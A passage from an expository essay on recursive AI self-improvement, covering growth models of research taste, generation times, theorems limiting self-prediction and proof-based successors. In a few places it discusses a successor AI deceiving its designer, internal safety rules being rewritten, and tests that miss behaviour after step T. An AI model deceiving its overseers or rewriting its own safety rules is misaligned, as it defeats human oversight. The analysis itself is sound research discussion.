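where c is a constant. Dividing by S turns this into a percentage growth rate, c × S^(m−β). Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(m−β), so the next doubling takes

2^(β−m)

times as long as the last. If m is greater than β, doublings get faster, and if m is smaller, they get slower. Here are four cases with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year:

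| m | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |

With m = 0.5, the self-improver gets better at research with every version but falls further behind the difficulty of the research. Its efficiency never hits a ceiling, unlike in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, but it grows only as the square of time, far slower than an explosion. With m = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in theory infinitely many fit into the first 7.7 years.

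This comes close to answering the argument about complexity directly, with m as the growth of foresight and β as the growth of what has to be foreseen. But β combines everything that makes progress harder, so it is high whether the easy ideas run out or the system becomes so tangled that each change needs more care. Research taste is also narrower than foresight, because it covers which experiments will raise efficiency but not how a successor will behave in untested situations.

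### How good is the estimate?

With the median values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, β is about 0.315 and m about 0.248, so taste alone isn't quite enough to keep doublings from slowing down. The authors count doublings of research speed, which depends on taste, so one of their doublings takes several doublings of efficiency. In their units, each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, or about 20% longer. This estimate is very uncertain. Doublings get faster from taste alone in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each one takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before.

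The value of m depends on two estimates. The first is how much research taste varies among people. It assumes that each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of an experiment by the same factor, and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. The second is how fast AI systems improve on this scale as effective compute grows. No historical record of AI research taste existed, so this estimate is based on how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on other tasks.

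That evidence is thin. A survey of 12 people gave some support for assuming a constant factor, but only within the human range. An early reader of the model asked whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would really have research ideas 50 times as good, and nobody knows. The formula implies about that figure before the model's upper limits on taste slow the growth. Tasks with a fixed standard, such as recognizing images, may also be a poor guide to a skill whose subject keeps changing.

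The group has revised the model twice. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected date of fully automated coding about a year and a half earlier, but barely changed the parameters for what happens afterwards. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed those parameters more. Lifland raised his estimate of how steeply taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. His co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead chose even higher slopes.

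In the model's formula for taste, m is proportional to the slope multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio. The table uses this to work out roughly what each choice implies, keeping β at 0.315 throughout:

| Whose estimate | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | m | Each doubling of research speed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the revision | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 times as long |
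| Lifland, revised | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 1.07 times as long |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 0.92 times as long |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | About 4 | 0.38 | 0.89 times as long |

Three people who share a model, an employer and most of their evidence disagree about whether gains in foresight compound or fade. Their inputs are similar, but the answer switches between compounding and fading within the range of their reasonable guesses. The full simulations, which vary β and much else, would widen the range of answers further.

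Lifland and Halstead's new values draw on a test of research taste by P-Zero Research. A reader who asked to see the test was told in the discussion under the update that it wasn't public yet. The update also slowed the fastest scenarios a little. In earlier versions, each software improvement made the AI researchers better immediately, but they now simulate the training run that has to come first.

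### Taste can go stale

Another of the model's early readers questioned whether taste rises with effective compute. On this view, taste consists of rules of thumb that researchers accumulate by seeing how experiments turn out. Reading every textbook gives a one-off boost. As the field advances, researchers face problems that the old rules don't fit, and the rules become less useful.

Ko and colleagues trained a forecasting model on past machine-learning runs, and it was much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. This is a small-scale example of how experience becomes less useful for prediction when the tasks change. A self-improving AI that works faster also reaches unfamiliar tasks sooner, so its experience becomes outdated faster.

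The growth equation can include this. Suppose existing taste loses a tenth of its value with each doubling of efficiency. That subtracts log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, from m. In the case with m = 1.2 and β = 1, each doubling would then take 0.97 times as long as the last instead of 0.87 times, and the acceleration would almost disappear. Lifland's original 0.248 would drop to about 0.1. The example is invented, but it shows that a modest loss could matter more than the revisions in the table.

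But a laboratory that runs more experiments also learns from more of them, so it can rebuild its taste faster, and the model doesn't count this benefit either. Some taste surely lasts, too, since advice such as "change one thing at a time" has stayed useful through many generations of technology. Someone could measure how well taste lasts by training a model on research up to a certain date and tracking how quickly its predictions get worse on later work.

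### More hardware, more copies

The analysis so far held hardware fixed, but companies keep adding more. If m is less than β but throughput keeps growing, efficiency growth eventually stops slowing and settles at a steady exponential rate, equal to the growth rate of throughput divided by β − m. With β = 1 and m = 0.5, a laboratory that doubles its throughput every two years doubles its software efficiency every year. Foresight still grows more slowly than difficulty in this case, but the added hardware makes up the difference.

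*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a model based on the AI Futures one, with fewer parts and deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. The METR researcher behind it suspects that current trends will produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman research taste.

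More efficient software also lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The philosopher Toby Ord works through the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), using a standard equation from the economics of growth. Let A be efficiency and C the computing power given to AI research, so that the amount of AI labour is C × A. Then

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is productivity per researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. With C fixed, A appears on the right-hand side to the power 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

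Copies can therefore substitute for taste. If a self-improver gains from both, and their effects multiply, growth accelerates when λ + m is greater than β. AI Futures gives this route less weight because it expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to leave the extra copies with little to do. In that case, λ is close to zero and the result again depends on taste.

### How long each version takes

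The row with m = 1.2 has infinitely many doublings in 7.7 years. Nobody expects that to happen, and the usual explanation is that growth will hit a physical limit first. Ord gives a different explanation, which would hold even if intelligence had no limit.

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but a self-improving AI improves in steps. Someone has to find an improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work before the next round can benefit. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each round, however big its improvement, adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date.

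Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose a new version arrives every year and raises the level by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than 3 million. That is much faster than exponential growth, but the level stays finite in every year.

Ord proves that a true blow-up requires both that generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and that capability grows without bound over those generations. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, and no rate of improvement produces a blow-up. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and even improvements that shrink like 1/n are enough.

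Even in continuous models, capability can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time. Under the equation dA/dt = A log A, for example, it grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every point in time. Most forecasters use power-law equations, which can't represent this case because any faster-than-exponential growth in them reaches infinity in finite time.

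In Ord's examples, generation times for AI range from decades for a new way of making chips, to months for a better pre-training method, to seconds for a change to the *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it act. The fast improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they will probably run out unless the slow ones progress too.

In the m = 1.2 case, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If training and checking a successor takes at least that long, the smooth curve stops describing growth well around that point. Ord thinks growth would plausibly go through several phases. It starts as an exponential at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens each round. When the rounds can't get any shorter, it becomes a faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. One reason he gives for levelling off is a system "straining under the growing size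 or complexity", which is the complexity brake acting on an explosion already under way. This could happen long before the system reached the best possible design.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

Ord also points out that many models of an intelligence explosion instead describe what he calls an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. In these models, A stands for computational efficiency, so its growth means that the same work needs fewer chips. This may be a lower limit on what would happen, since the extra labour could also go into making the AI more intelligent, but that step still needs to be modelled. The AI Futures Model attempts this by linking effective compute to taste, so its results depend heavily on the slope of that link.

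Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord doubts that current methods could succeed at tasks with no clear way to rate the result, even with unlimited effective compute. A self-improving AI can easily check whether a change made training 5% faster, but it can't easily check whether the change made its successor more likely to deceive users in some unusual situation. Gains in its judgment about which efficiency experiments to run could therefore compound while its foresight about side effects barely improved.

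Some measures can even become infinite without the AI gaining unlimited ability. If an AI's error rate on a set of tasks falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but the AI has only become reliable at those tasks. Ord gives a similar warning about METR's widely used *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system might still be slow to learn anything new.

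### What a few years of data can show

Suppose an AI company reports that some good measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This acceleration would not be enough to show that capability will become infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would be about 300 times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date.

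Ord shows that, in general, whether growth blows up depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited stretch can't confirm or rule out a blow-up without an assumption about the rest. The same limit applies to comparing m with β. A laboratory could find that m is greater than β today, then find that it is smaller three versions later, when the next improvements need a kind of taste that its models lack. Ord would still count the first finding as evidence, especially if someone tracked how the values were changing.

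Generation time is easier to measure than either exponent, and he suggests requiring leading laboratories to report it, particularly for pre-training and for reinforcement learning. If a company's time from one model to the next falls from six months to six weeks, that is evidence of how fast the process is moving, whatever the shape of the curve. Speed also matters for safety in cases that no theorist would call an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the people checking each successor would face a decade of progress every year.

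## Check the limits on predicting oneself

A few years of data can't show whether gains in foresight will keep compounding, but a mathematical proof might. If no system could predict another as complex as itself, a self-improving AI's foresight would eventually fall short, however good its research taste became. Several writers have argued for such a limit, and computer science has theorems that resemble it. These arguments and theorems depend heavily on their assumptions, because predicting every possible program correctly is far harder than predicting the next one.

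### Hayek's argument from counting

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that a brain can never fully explain its own operations. To explain something, in his account, is to build a model of it in the brain, which comes down to classifying it. He then counted:

1. An object's complexity is the number of classes, n, that it can belong to.
2. An apparatus that sorts such objects must respond differently to every combination of classes. If an object either belongs or doesn't belong to each class, there are 2ⁿ combinations.
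3. The apparatus's complexity is the number of different responses it can give. Since 2ⁿ is always larger than n, the apparatus is more complex than anything it sorts.
4. So no apparatus can explain another of its own complexity, and that includes itself.

Hayek's simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine has to respond to many. In a more complex example with ten classes, the apparatus needs 1,024 responses. Lewis (2017) describes Hayek's main argument as computational, meaning that it doesn't depend on the mind having properties that its parts lack. If the argument works for brains, it should also work for computers.

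The apparatus looks more complex in step 3 only because Hayek counted the object's parts but the apparatus's possible states. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so an apparatus with ten switches can register every combination of ten classes. The object and the apparatus therefore each have about ten parts and 1,024 possible states.

A related argument is sound. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to sort those 1,024 combinations into two groups. An apparatus that could model any of these ways of sorting would need at least 1,024 switches, far more than the ten needed to register an object. A general theory of sorters is therefore much bigger than a typical input to one. But a system predicting itself has to model only one sorter, which may have a short description.

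Hayek also made two concessions that matter for self-improvement. First, he accepted that we can understand the principle on which something works without being able to predict the details. Physicists know how waves form but will probably never predict the shape of a particular wave on the ocean. Knowing the principle may be enough to improve a design. Second, he thought it logically possible that people who understood the principle of the brain could build a machine that predicted what a brain would do. That machine couldn't fully explain itself, but a more complex one might explain it. So even on Hayek's terms, the limit would rise with each version.

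### A program that contains its own description

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a more intuitive argument that self-knowledge is impossible: a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves none to record the results. Any memory it adds becomes part of the system it has to model, so adding memory never solves the problem.

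The mathematician Stephen Kleene had already shown in 1938 that there is no such regress, at least for descriptions. His recursion theorem guarantees that for any mechanical procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). A programmer can therefore write any program as though it had access to its own full source code.

The simplest case is a program that prints itself. This one, in the language Python, is 31 characters long:

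```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap marked %r. The last part of the program fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The program uses the same text twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its description in the same two ways.

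The trick works for programs of any size. A program of a million characters grows to about two million if it keeps a separate quoted copy of itself, but by only a few characters if it stores its text once and runs it from there. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that this isn't a paradox because a finite text can contain a description that generates the whole text, even though it can't contain a word-for-word copy of itself as a smaller part.

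An AI company's full description of its model is a file of weights and the code that runs it, and an agent with access to the company's computers can store as many copies as it likes. If a full description of itself were all a system needed to improve itself, today's systems would already meet the requirement.

### Why a description is not foresight

Simulation is the obvious way to turn a description into a prediction, but no program can finish a step-by-step simulation of itself before it acts. Suppose a program takes a million steps to reach a decision. If it simulated that whole run along the way, the simulation alone would take at least a million steps. The program would still have other work to do, so it would take more than a million steps in total, which contradicts the starting figure.

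A shortcut might help a program predict its own decisions, but only if the program was doing unnecessary computation. If a faster calculation always gave the same decision, the program could use that calculation instead. The faster program would then have the same difficulty predicting itself.

This limit applies only to exact predictions of a whole run. It may take much less work to find out whether a program will crash, or roughly how well it will do on a test. For example, researchers can use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from runs that use a tiny fraction of the computing power. A self-improver can also run a copy of itself in a test environment before it acts. This is testing rather than foresight, but it often serves the same purpose.

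#### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general shortcut can work out what every program will do just by examining it, or even whether it will ever stop.

Suppose a program H could always report correctly whether any given program would stop on any given input. We could use H to write a program D that takes a program p and runs H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "loops". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports, so H can't exist.

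In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky relates the halting problem to program size. If a program can correctly determine whether each program up to a certain size will halt, that size can exceed its own by at most a small constant. He expects real solvers to fall far short of this limit. He would be astonished if a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with 500 states could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50.

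#### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to almost any property of what a program computes. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has it.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for whether a program stops. Suppose the property is "solves the task well", and we already have a program G that does. For any program p, we can write a new program that first runs p and, if p stops, behaves like G. If p never stops, the new program never answers, so it doesn't solve the task. The new program therefore solves the task well exactly when p stops. A perfect test for the property would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

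Zhang and colleagues apply this to self-improvement and call the result the "incompleteness of foresight". They give each program a score that depends only on what it computes and then set a pass mark. If some programs pass and others fail, no method can always tell whether a proposed successor passes.

Both theorems assume that the method must handle every program, always answer and never be wrong. A designer can relax all three conditions by considering only designs it understands, rejecting any it can't assess, and accepting a small risk of error. Programmers have written reliable software for decades despite these theorems.

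A language model does a bounded amount of calculation for each token, so it always stops if we limit the length of its answers. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out checking its behaviour on every prompt of 20 tokens. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such prompts, too many for anyone to check in practice.

### Legg's theorem about predictors

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines how complex a predictor has to be. Legg measured complexity by *description length*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. His predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

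Every predictor fails on at least one sequence. To build that sequence, run the predictor on the symbols so far and write down the opposite of its guess each time. The program that does this consists of the predictor plus an instruction to swap 0 and 1, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. It follows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must satisfy

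complexity of predictor > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It has a built-in number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing symbols forever. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits at once and waits until h of them have produced enough symbols. It can then ignore the rest and follow a program whose output matches the sequence so far. Such a predictor exists for every n, but no general method can calculate h.

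To learn *every* sequence up to a given level of complexity, a predictor must get longer in proportion to that level. This theorem resembles the complexity brake, but it doesn't prevent a simple predictor from learning some sequences that are far more complex than itself. For instance, if a sequence repeats a random string of a million bits forever, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict it perfectly.

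The sequences that need a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg showed that one predictor of fixed size can learn any sequence that some program generates quickly enough that, beyond some point, the nth symbol always appears within 2ⁿ steps. For the hundredth symbol, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps. The predictor can fail only if every program for the sequence exceeds the limit infinitely often, so the theorem's hard cases have little relevance to sequences a real computer could produce.

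The fixed-size predictor is impractical, though, because it tries every short program, which can take up to about 5 × 10¹⁸ steps by the 30th symbol. Its limit is time rather than description length. Legg notes that the basic argument still works when time counts as part of complexity: a predictor with a limited amount of time per symbol will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate. A successor with more computing power than its designer could therefore make the designer's predictions fail, for example by running the designer's predictor and doing the opposite. This is a reason to worry about a successor that is trying to deceive its designer, but it doesn't show that ordinary successors are hard to predict.

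#### Predictors that nobody can prove are good

Legg's second theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms strong enough to express statements of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n". Beyond some value of n, the axioms can't prove any of these statements, even though infinitely many of them are true.

Suppose they could. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of a statement about n, and print the predictor that the statement described. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits to write down. But by the first theorem, the predictor it prints has a complexity of at least about n. For large n this is a contradiction, because a predictor's complexity can't exceed the length of a program that prints it.

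Legg estimated that this happens at an n of around 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, so the limit applies well within the range of ordinary programs. The statement that becomes unprovable is very strong, but weaker statements remain provable, and Legg proved that the fixed-size predictor learns every quickly generated sequence. He concluded that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, which is largely how companies build language models.

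### Mahoney's logarithm

In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, the data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney cites Legg's paper and asks whether a simple program could make up for its lack of knowledge with brute force. Legg's fixed-size predictor does this in principle. Mahoney's later theorem instead concerns how much a program's description can grow when it improves itself without outside help.

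*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) requires agents to work out for themselves how to improve, without outside information about it. It also rules out random changes followed by selection by an outside judge.

Yampolskiy summarizes the formal model that Mahoney published in 2010. Each program has a numerical goal and, given a special input, prints the next program, which does better at that goal. Mahoney proved that the description length of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

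The reason is simple. To specify the nth program, it is enough to give the first one and the instruction "do this n − 1 times". If P₁ is the first program and Pₙ the nth, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c

where K is description length, c is a constant, and the logarithms are the cost of writing down n. After a million versions, the extra cost of n is about 30 bits, or less than four characters of text. Yampolskiy takes the result to mean that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

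The growth isn't zero, though people have claimed that a machine can't produce another with a longer description than its own. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in the same discussion (quoted in McCabe 2008). His machine copies itself, adding one to a model number stored in its memory each time. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many descriptions are as short as the original's, so some descendants must have longer ones. The model number is the source of the logarithm in Mahoney's formula, and it lengthens the machine's description without making the machine any better.

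#### Description length is not ability

That example begins the best reply to Mahoney. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky observes that random noise has the greatest possible description length. A mind that absorbed "a bucket of random bits" would have a much longer description but no new abilities.

A short program can also produce something very capable. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates 10⁴⁴ organisms as they compete and evolve, and then prints the winner. The winner may be much more capable than the organisms at the start, but its description length is no greater than the program's. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its description length barely grew, because a short program could have supplied the random numbers it used.

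Yudkowsky also finds a logical gap in the argument that self-improvement needs a longer description. Solving every problem up to complexity N may require a solver of about complexity N, but making a solver more complex won't necessarily let it solve more problems.

Description length also ignores time. A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* restates the argument as saying that a machine can build only what it could already simulate, so there is no point in building it. But the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. An AI that does in a day what would have taken its predecessor a century is a better designer for practical purposes, even if their descriptions are equally long.

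Yampolskiy describes another argument with the same weakness, which concludes that a program can't rewrite itself into one that solves a problem it couldn't already solve. The reasoning is that the rewriting would be the program's own work, so the program could have solved the problem all along. The argument uses "can solve" both for what the program can do now and for anything it might eventually lead to. Yudkowsky compares such reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been an excellent physicist.

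#### What experiments add

A second reply is that real systems aren't closed. An experiment with two equally likely results can supply one bit of information, so 30 such experiments could add as much description length as a million closed rounds of self-improvement.

This is right for experiments on the outside world, such as finding out how people use a model, but less clearly right for training runs, the experiments that AI laboratories do most often. A training run is a calculation, so if a system already holds the code, the data and the random numbers, the result follows from them and adds almost nothing to the system's description length. The designer still didn't know the result beforehand, and learning it can be very valuable. For training runs, the better answer to Mahoney is that description length doesn't measure most of what a designer learns.

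Closed systems can still get stuck for other reasons. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on itself. The first pass might improve its speed by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more it would find no further improvements. Its methods are fixed, so it soon runs out of uses for them. A system that could invent new methods would get further, whether or not its description got longer.

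Logarithmic growth is an advantage when the quantity growing is running time. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines one class of self-improving systems and simulates a restricted version. The running time grew with the logarithm of the number of possibilities to search, so doubling the possibilities added only a fixed amount of time. This shows that a self-improving program can, in some settings, handle a growing search very well, but the model is small and formal, and AI research may not have such a convenient structure.

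### The "introspection threshold"

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues combined several of these ideas. They propose that an AI system needs *introspection*, which they define as the capacity to simulate its own operations, before it can keep improving itself without human help. They model this threshold on von Neumann's critical size. Their paper includes a conjecture that goes far beyond what its theorems support.

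#### What they prove

The construction starts from Kleene's theorem. A program obtains its own source code, simulates itself for up to T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation, and prints a modified version of itself. The limit T matters because without it the simulation might never end. The authors then prove four main things about programs of this kind:

- *Any program is reachable.* From such a starting point, some finite series of self-modifications leads to any program whatsoever, and no part of the original is safe from being rewritten.
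- *The structure is necessary for complete control.* A system that can write anything it chooses into any part of itself, with nobody supplying it with its own code, must contain a description of itself and the machinery to expand it.
- *Foresight is incomplete.* This is the version of Rice's theorem described above.
- *Internal rules are not guaranteed.* Since every part can be rewritten, a safety rule inside the program is never permanent by construction. Only something outside it, which the program can't alter, can enforce the rule unconditionally.

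The first result is weaker than it sounds. Its proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that counts through all possible strings until it reaches the target. Counting through the strings of up to 1,000 bits takes about 10³⁰¹ versions. So the theorem shows that the program's structure doesn't prevent it from reaching a better design, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

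The proof of the second result uses the edit that changes nothing. A system that can make any edit to itself can make this one, and to do so it has to output its whole source code. Since it can't contain a literal copy of that code, it must contain a description that generates one.

The paper also shows how to fit the program with a proof-based evaluator, which links it to work on provably better successors and to Löb's theorem. Those topics raise questions about trust more than about prediction.

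#### What they conjecture

The conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it begins with this introspective structure. A stronger informal version is that every round brings real gains once self-modelling reaches a critical level, while below that level errors build up and improvement stalls or reverses.

The necessity theorem doesn't prove this, because improvement requires much less than complete control. An engineer can improve a car without being able to replace every part with whatever object they choose. Similarly, an AI system could keep improving its training recipe without being able to set every weight to a chosen value.

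The formal structure also doesn't separate capable systems from feeble ones. A small program could meet the definition by simulating itself for a few steps and then adding one to a number in its own code. It would go on modifying itself forever without getting better at anything. The authors accept that the structure alone doesn't guarantee better performance, which depends on how well the system evaluates and chooses its changes. But the argument about foresight is about those abilities, and the theorems don't cover them.

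The assumption that nobody supplies the system with its own code is also doubtful for AI companies. Zhang and colleagues treat a system that gets its code from outside as dependent on that help. But if the self-improver is a team of agents with access to the company's files, the weights and the code are already part of it. Zhang and colleagues add that a network's weights are numerical, so a model can reflect on them only approximately, with errors that build up. That may be true of a model trying to recall its own weights, but software can copy a weights file exactly.

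The limit on simulation, which formalizes a familiar weakness of testing, is the most realistic part of the construction. A successor that behaves well for T steps may behave badly at step T + 1, and raising T takes more computing time.

### Which limits grow with the system

A limit can rule out perfect foresight without making foresight harder to improve. It affects whether foresight keeps up with complexity only if it gets tighter as the system grows. The table compares the results on that point.

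| Result | What it rules out | What changes as systems grow |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | A method that is always right about every program | Nothing; they apply equally to people and to any future AI |
| Cost of self-simulation | Finishing an exact simulation of oneself before acting | The cost rises in proportion to the length of the run |
| Legg's first theorem | A short predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n | The predictor must lengthen in proportion to n |
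| Legg's second theorem | Proof that a predictor learns every such sequence | Nothing, once n is past a fixed point |
| Mahoney's theorem | Fast growth in description length without outside information | The allowed length rises with the logarithm of the number of versions |

Only the second and third rows show how the resources needed for prediction grow with a system's complexity, and in both they grow proportionally. Suppose each version uses twice as much computing power as the last. A designer that simulated its successor's whole run on its own hardware would need twice its own running time, and so would the next designer. No designer gets full foresight this way, but the relative gap doesn't grow from one version to the next.

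Mahoney's theorem also concerns a rate, but that of description length, which grows slowly and can stay almost constant while ability rises enormously.

Yampolskiy suggests that a system might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex. He calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. It would favour the pessimist, because a self-improver could start out able to analyse itself completely and lose that ability as it improved. Yampolskiy gives the example of a squirrel, which can't understand how a squirrel's brain works.

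If that were true, proportional gains in foresight would not be enough. But Yampolskiy offers it only as a possibility, and none of the theorems implies it. It would also be more likely for a tangled design than for a modular one, so a self-improving AI might have some control over how fast the difficulty grew. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) identifies the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in its model of acceleration, and no theorem about self-prediction gives its value.

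## Check the limits on proving a successor better

A designer can sometimes prove that a program has a property without predicting everything the program will do. For example, programmers can prove that a sorting routine always returns a sorted list without trying it on every list. If a self-improving AI could prove in the same way that each successor was better than the last, the successors' complexity would matter much less.

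### A machine that improves itself by proof

The *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its surroundings, and a second program that searches for proofs.
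2. Its designer supplies axioms, the statements that proofs may start from. They describe the hardware, the starting software, the environment as far as anyone knows it, and the rewards and costs of what the machine does. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom makes the total reward rise by 3 whenever a particular input arrives.
3. The proof searcher tries out pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof that it is useful.
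4. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The statement to prove is

E[u | rewrite now] > E[u | leave the software alone]

where u is the total reward over the rest of the machine's life and E is the expected value. Leaving the software alone includes going on with the search and perhaps finding something better later. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 5% faster today but stop it from finding one next week that doubled its speed. The inequality could then be false, and a machine with true axioms would not make the rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine does make globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its starting method of search.

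The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements can't be proved from the axioms, even with unlimited computing power. Others have proofs too long to find in time. With ten options at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible 50-step proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs. This is much faster than going through the proofs in order, but only when the proof is regular enough for a short program to produce.

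Engineers constantly make useful changes without proof, and Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements by trying 700 changes and measuring the results. These are counterexamples to Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about this limit, which is that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". A Gödel machine could use such measurements too, since it only has to prove something about expected reward and can reason from any data it has received. But it would need axioms, which nobody has written, specifying how a five-minute trial of a small model relates to a long run of a large one, and how a lower loss relates to reward.

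The self-improving programs that people have built keep the Gödel machine's name but don't prove that a change is an improvement before making it. Zhang and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code and relies on outside benchmarks to tell whether a change helped, and the Huxley Gödel Machine, which statistically estimates the long-term promise of whole lines of descent. They also report that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. In one method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds.

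### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Adding more axioms would let a Gödel machine prove more, but there is one useful thing that no reasonable set of axioms can prove. Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check. T ⊢ P means "T proves P", and □P is the same claim stated inside T.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, covers any consistent theory that includes enough basic arithmetic. Such a theory cannot prove that it is consistent:

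T ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1)

The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. Trusting T means accepting this statement for every P. By Löb's theorem, however, T can prove □P → P only if T also proves P.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Logicians can construct such a sentence much as programmers construct a program that contains its own description. Suppose T proves □P → P. Then:

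1. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is mechanical. Since S is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P", T proves P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □S → □P.
3. Combining that with □P → P, T proves □S → P. But that is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
4. By the first step, T proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is 0 = 1. If T could prove its own consistency, it could also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and would therefore prove 0 = 1.

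### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how this causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a successor. Their agent takes an action only if T proves that the action serves the agent's goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster.

The agent doesn't know what the successor will do, so it can't check the actions one by one. It has to prove that, for every action b, if the successor does b, then b is good. The successor's design gives it half of that:

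the successor does b → □(b is good)

To finish, the agent needs

□(b is good) → b is good

for every b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for the actions that it already proves are good. If T proved it for all actions, T would also prove that every action is good, including disastrous ones.

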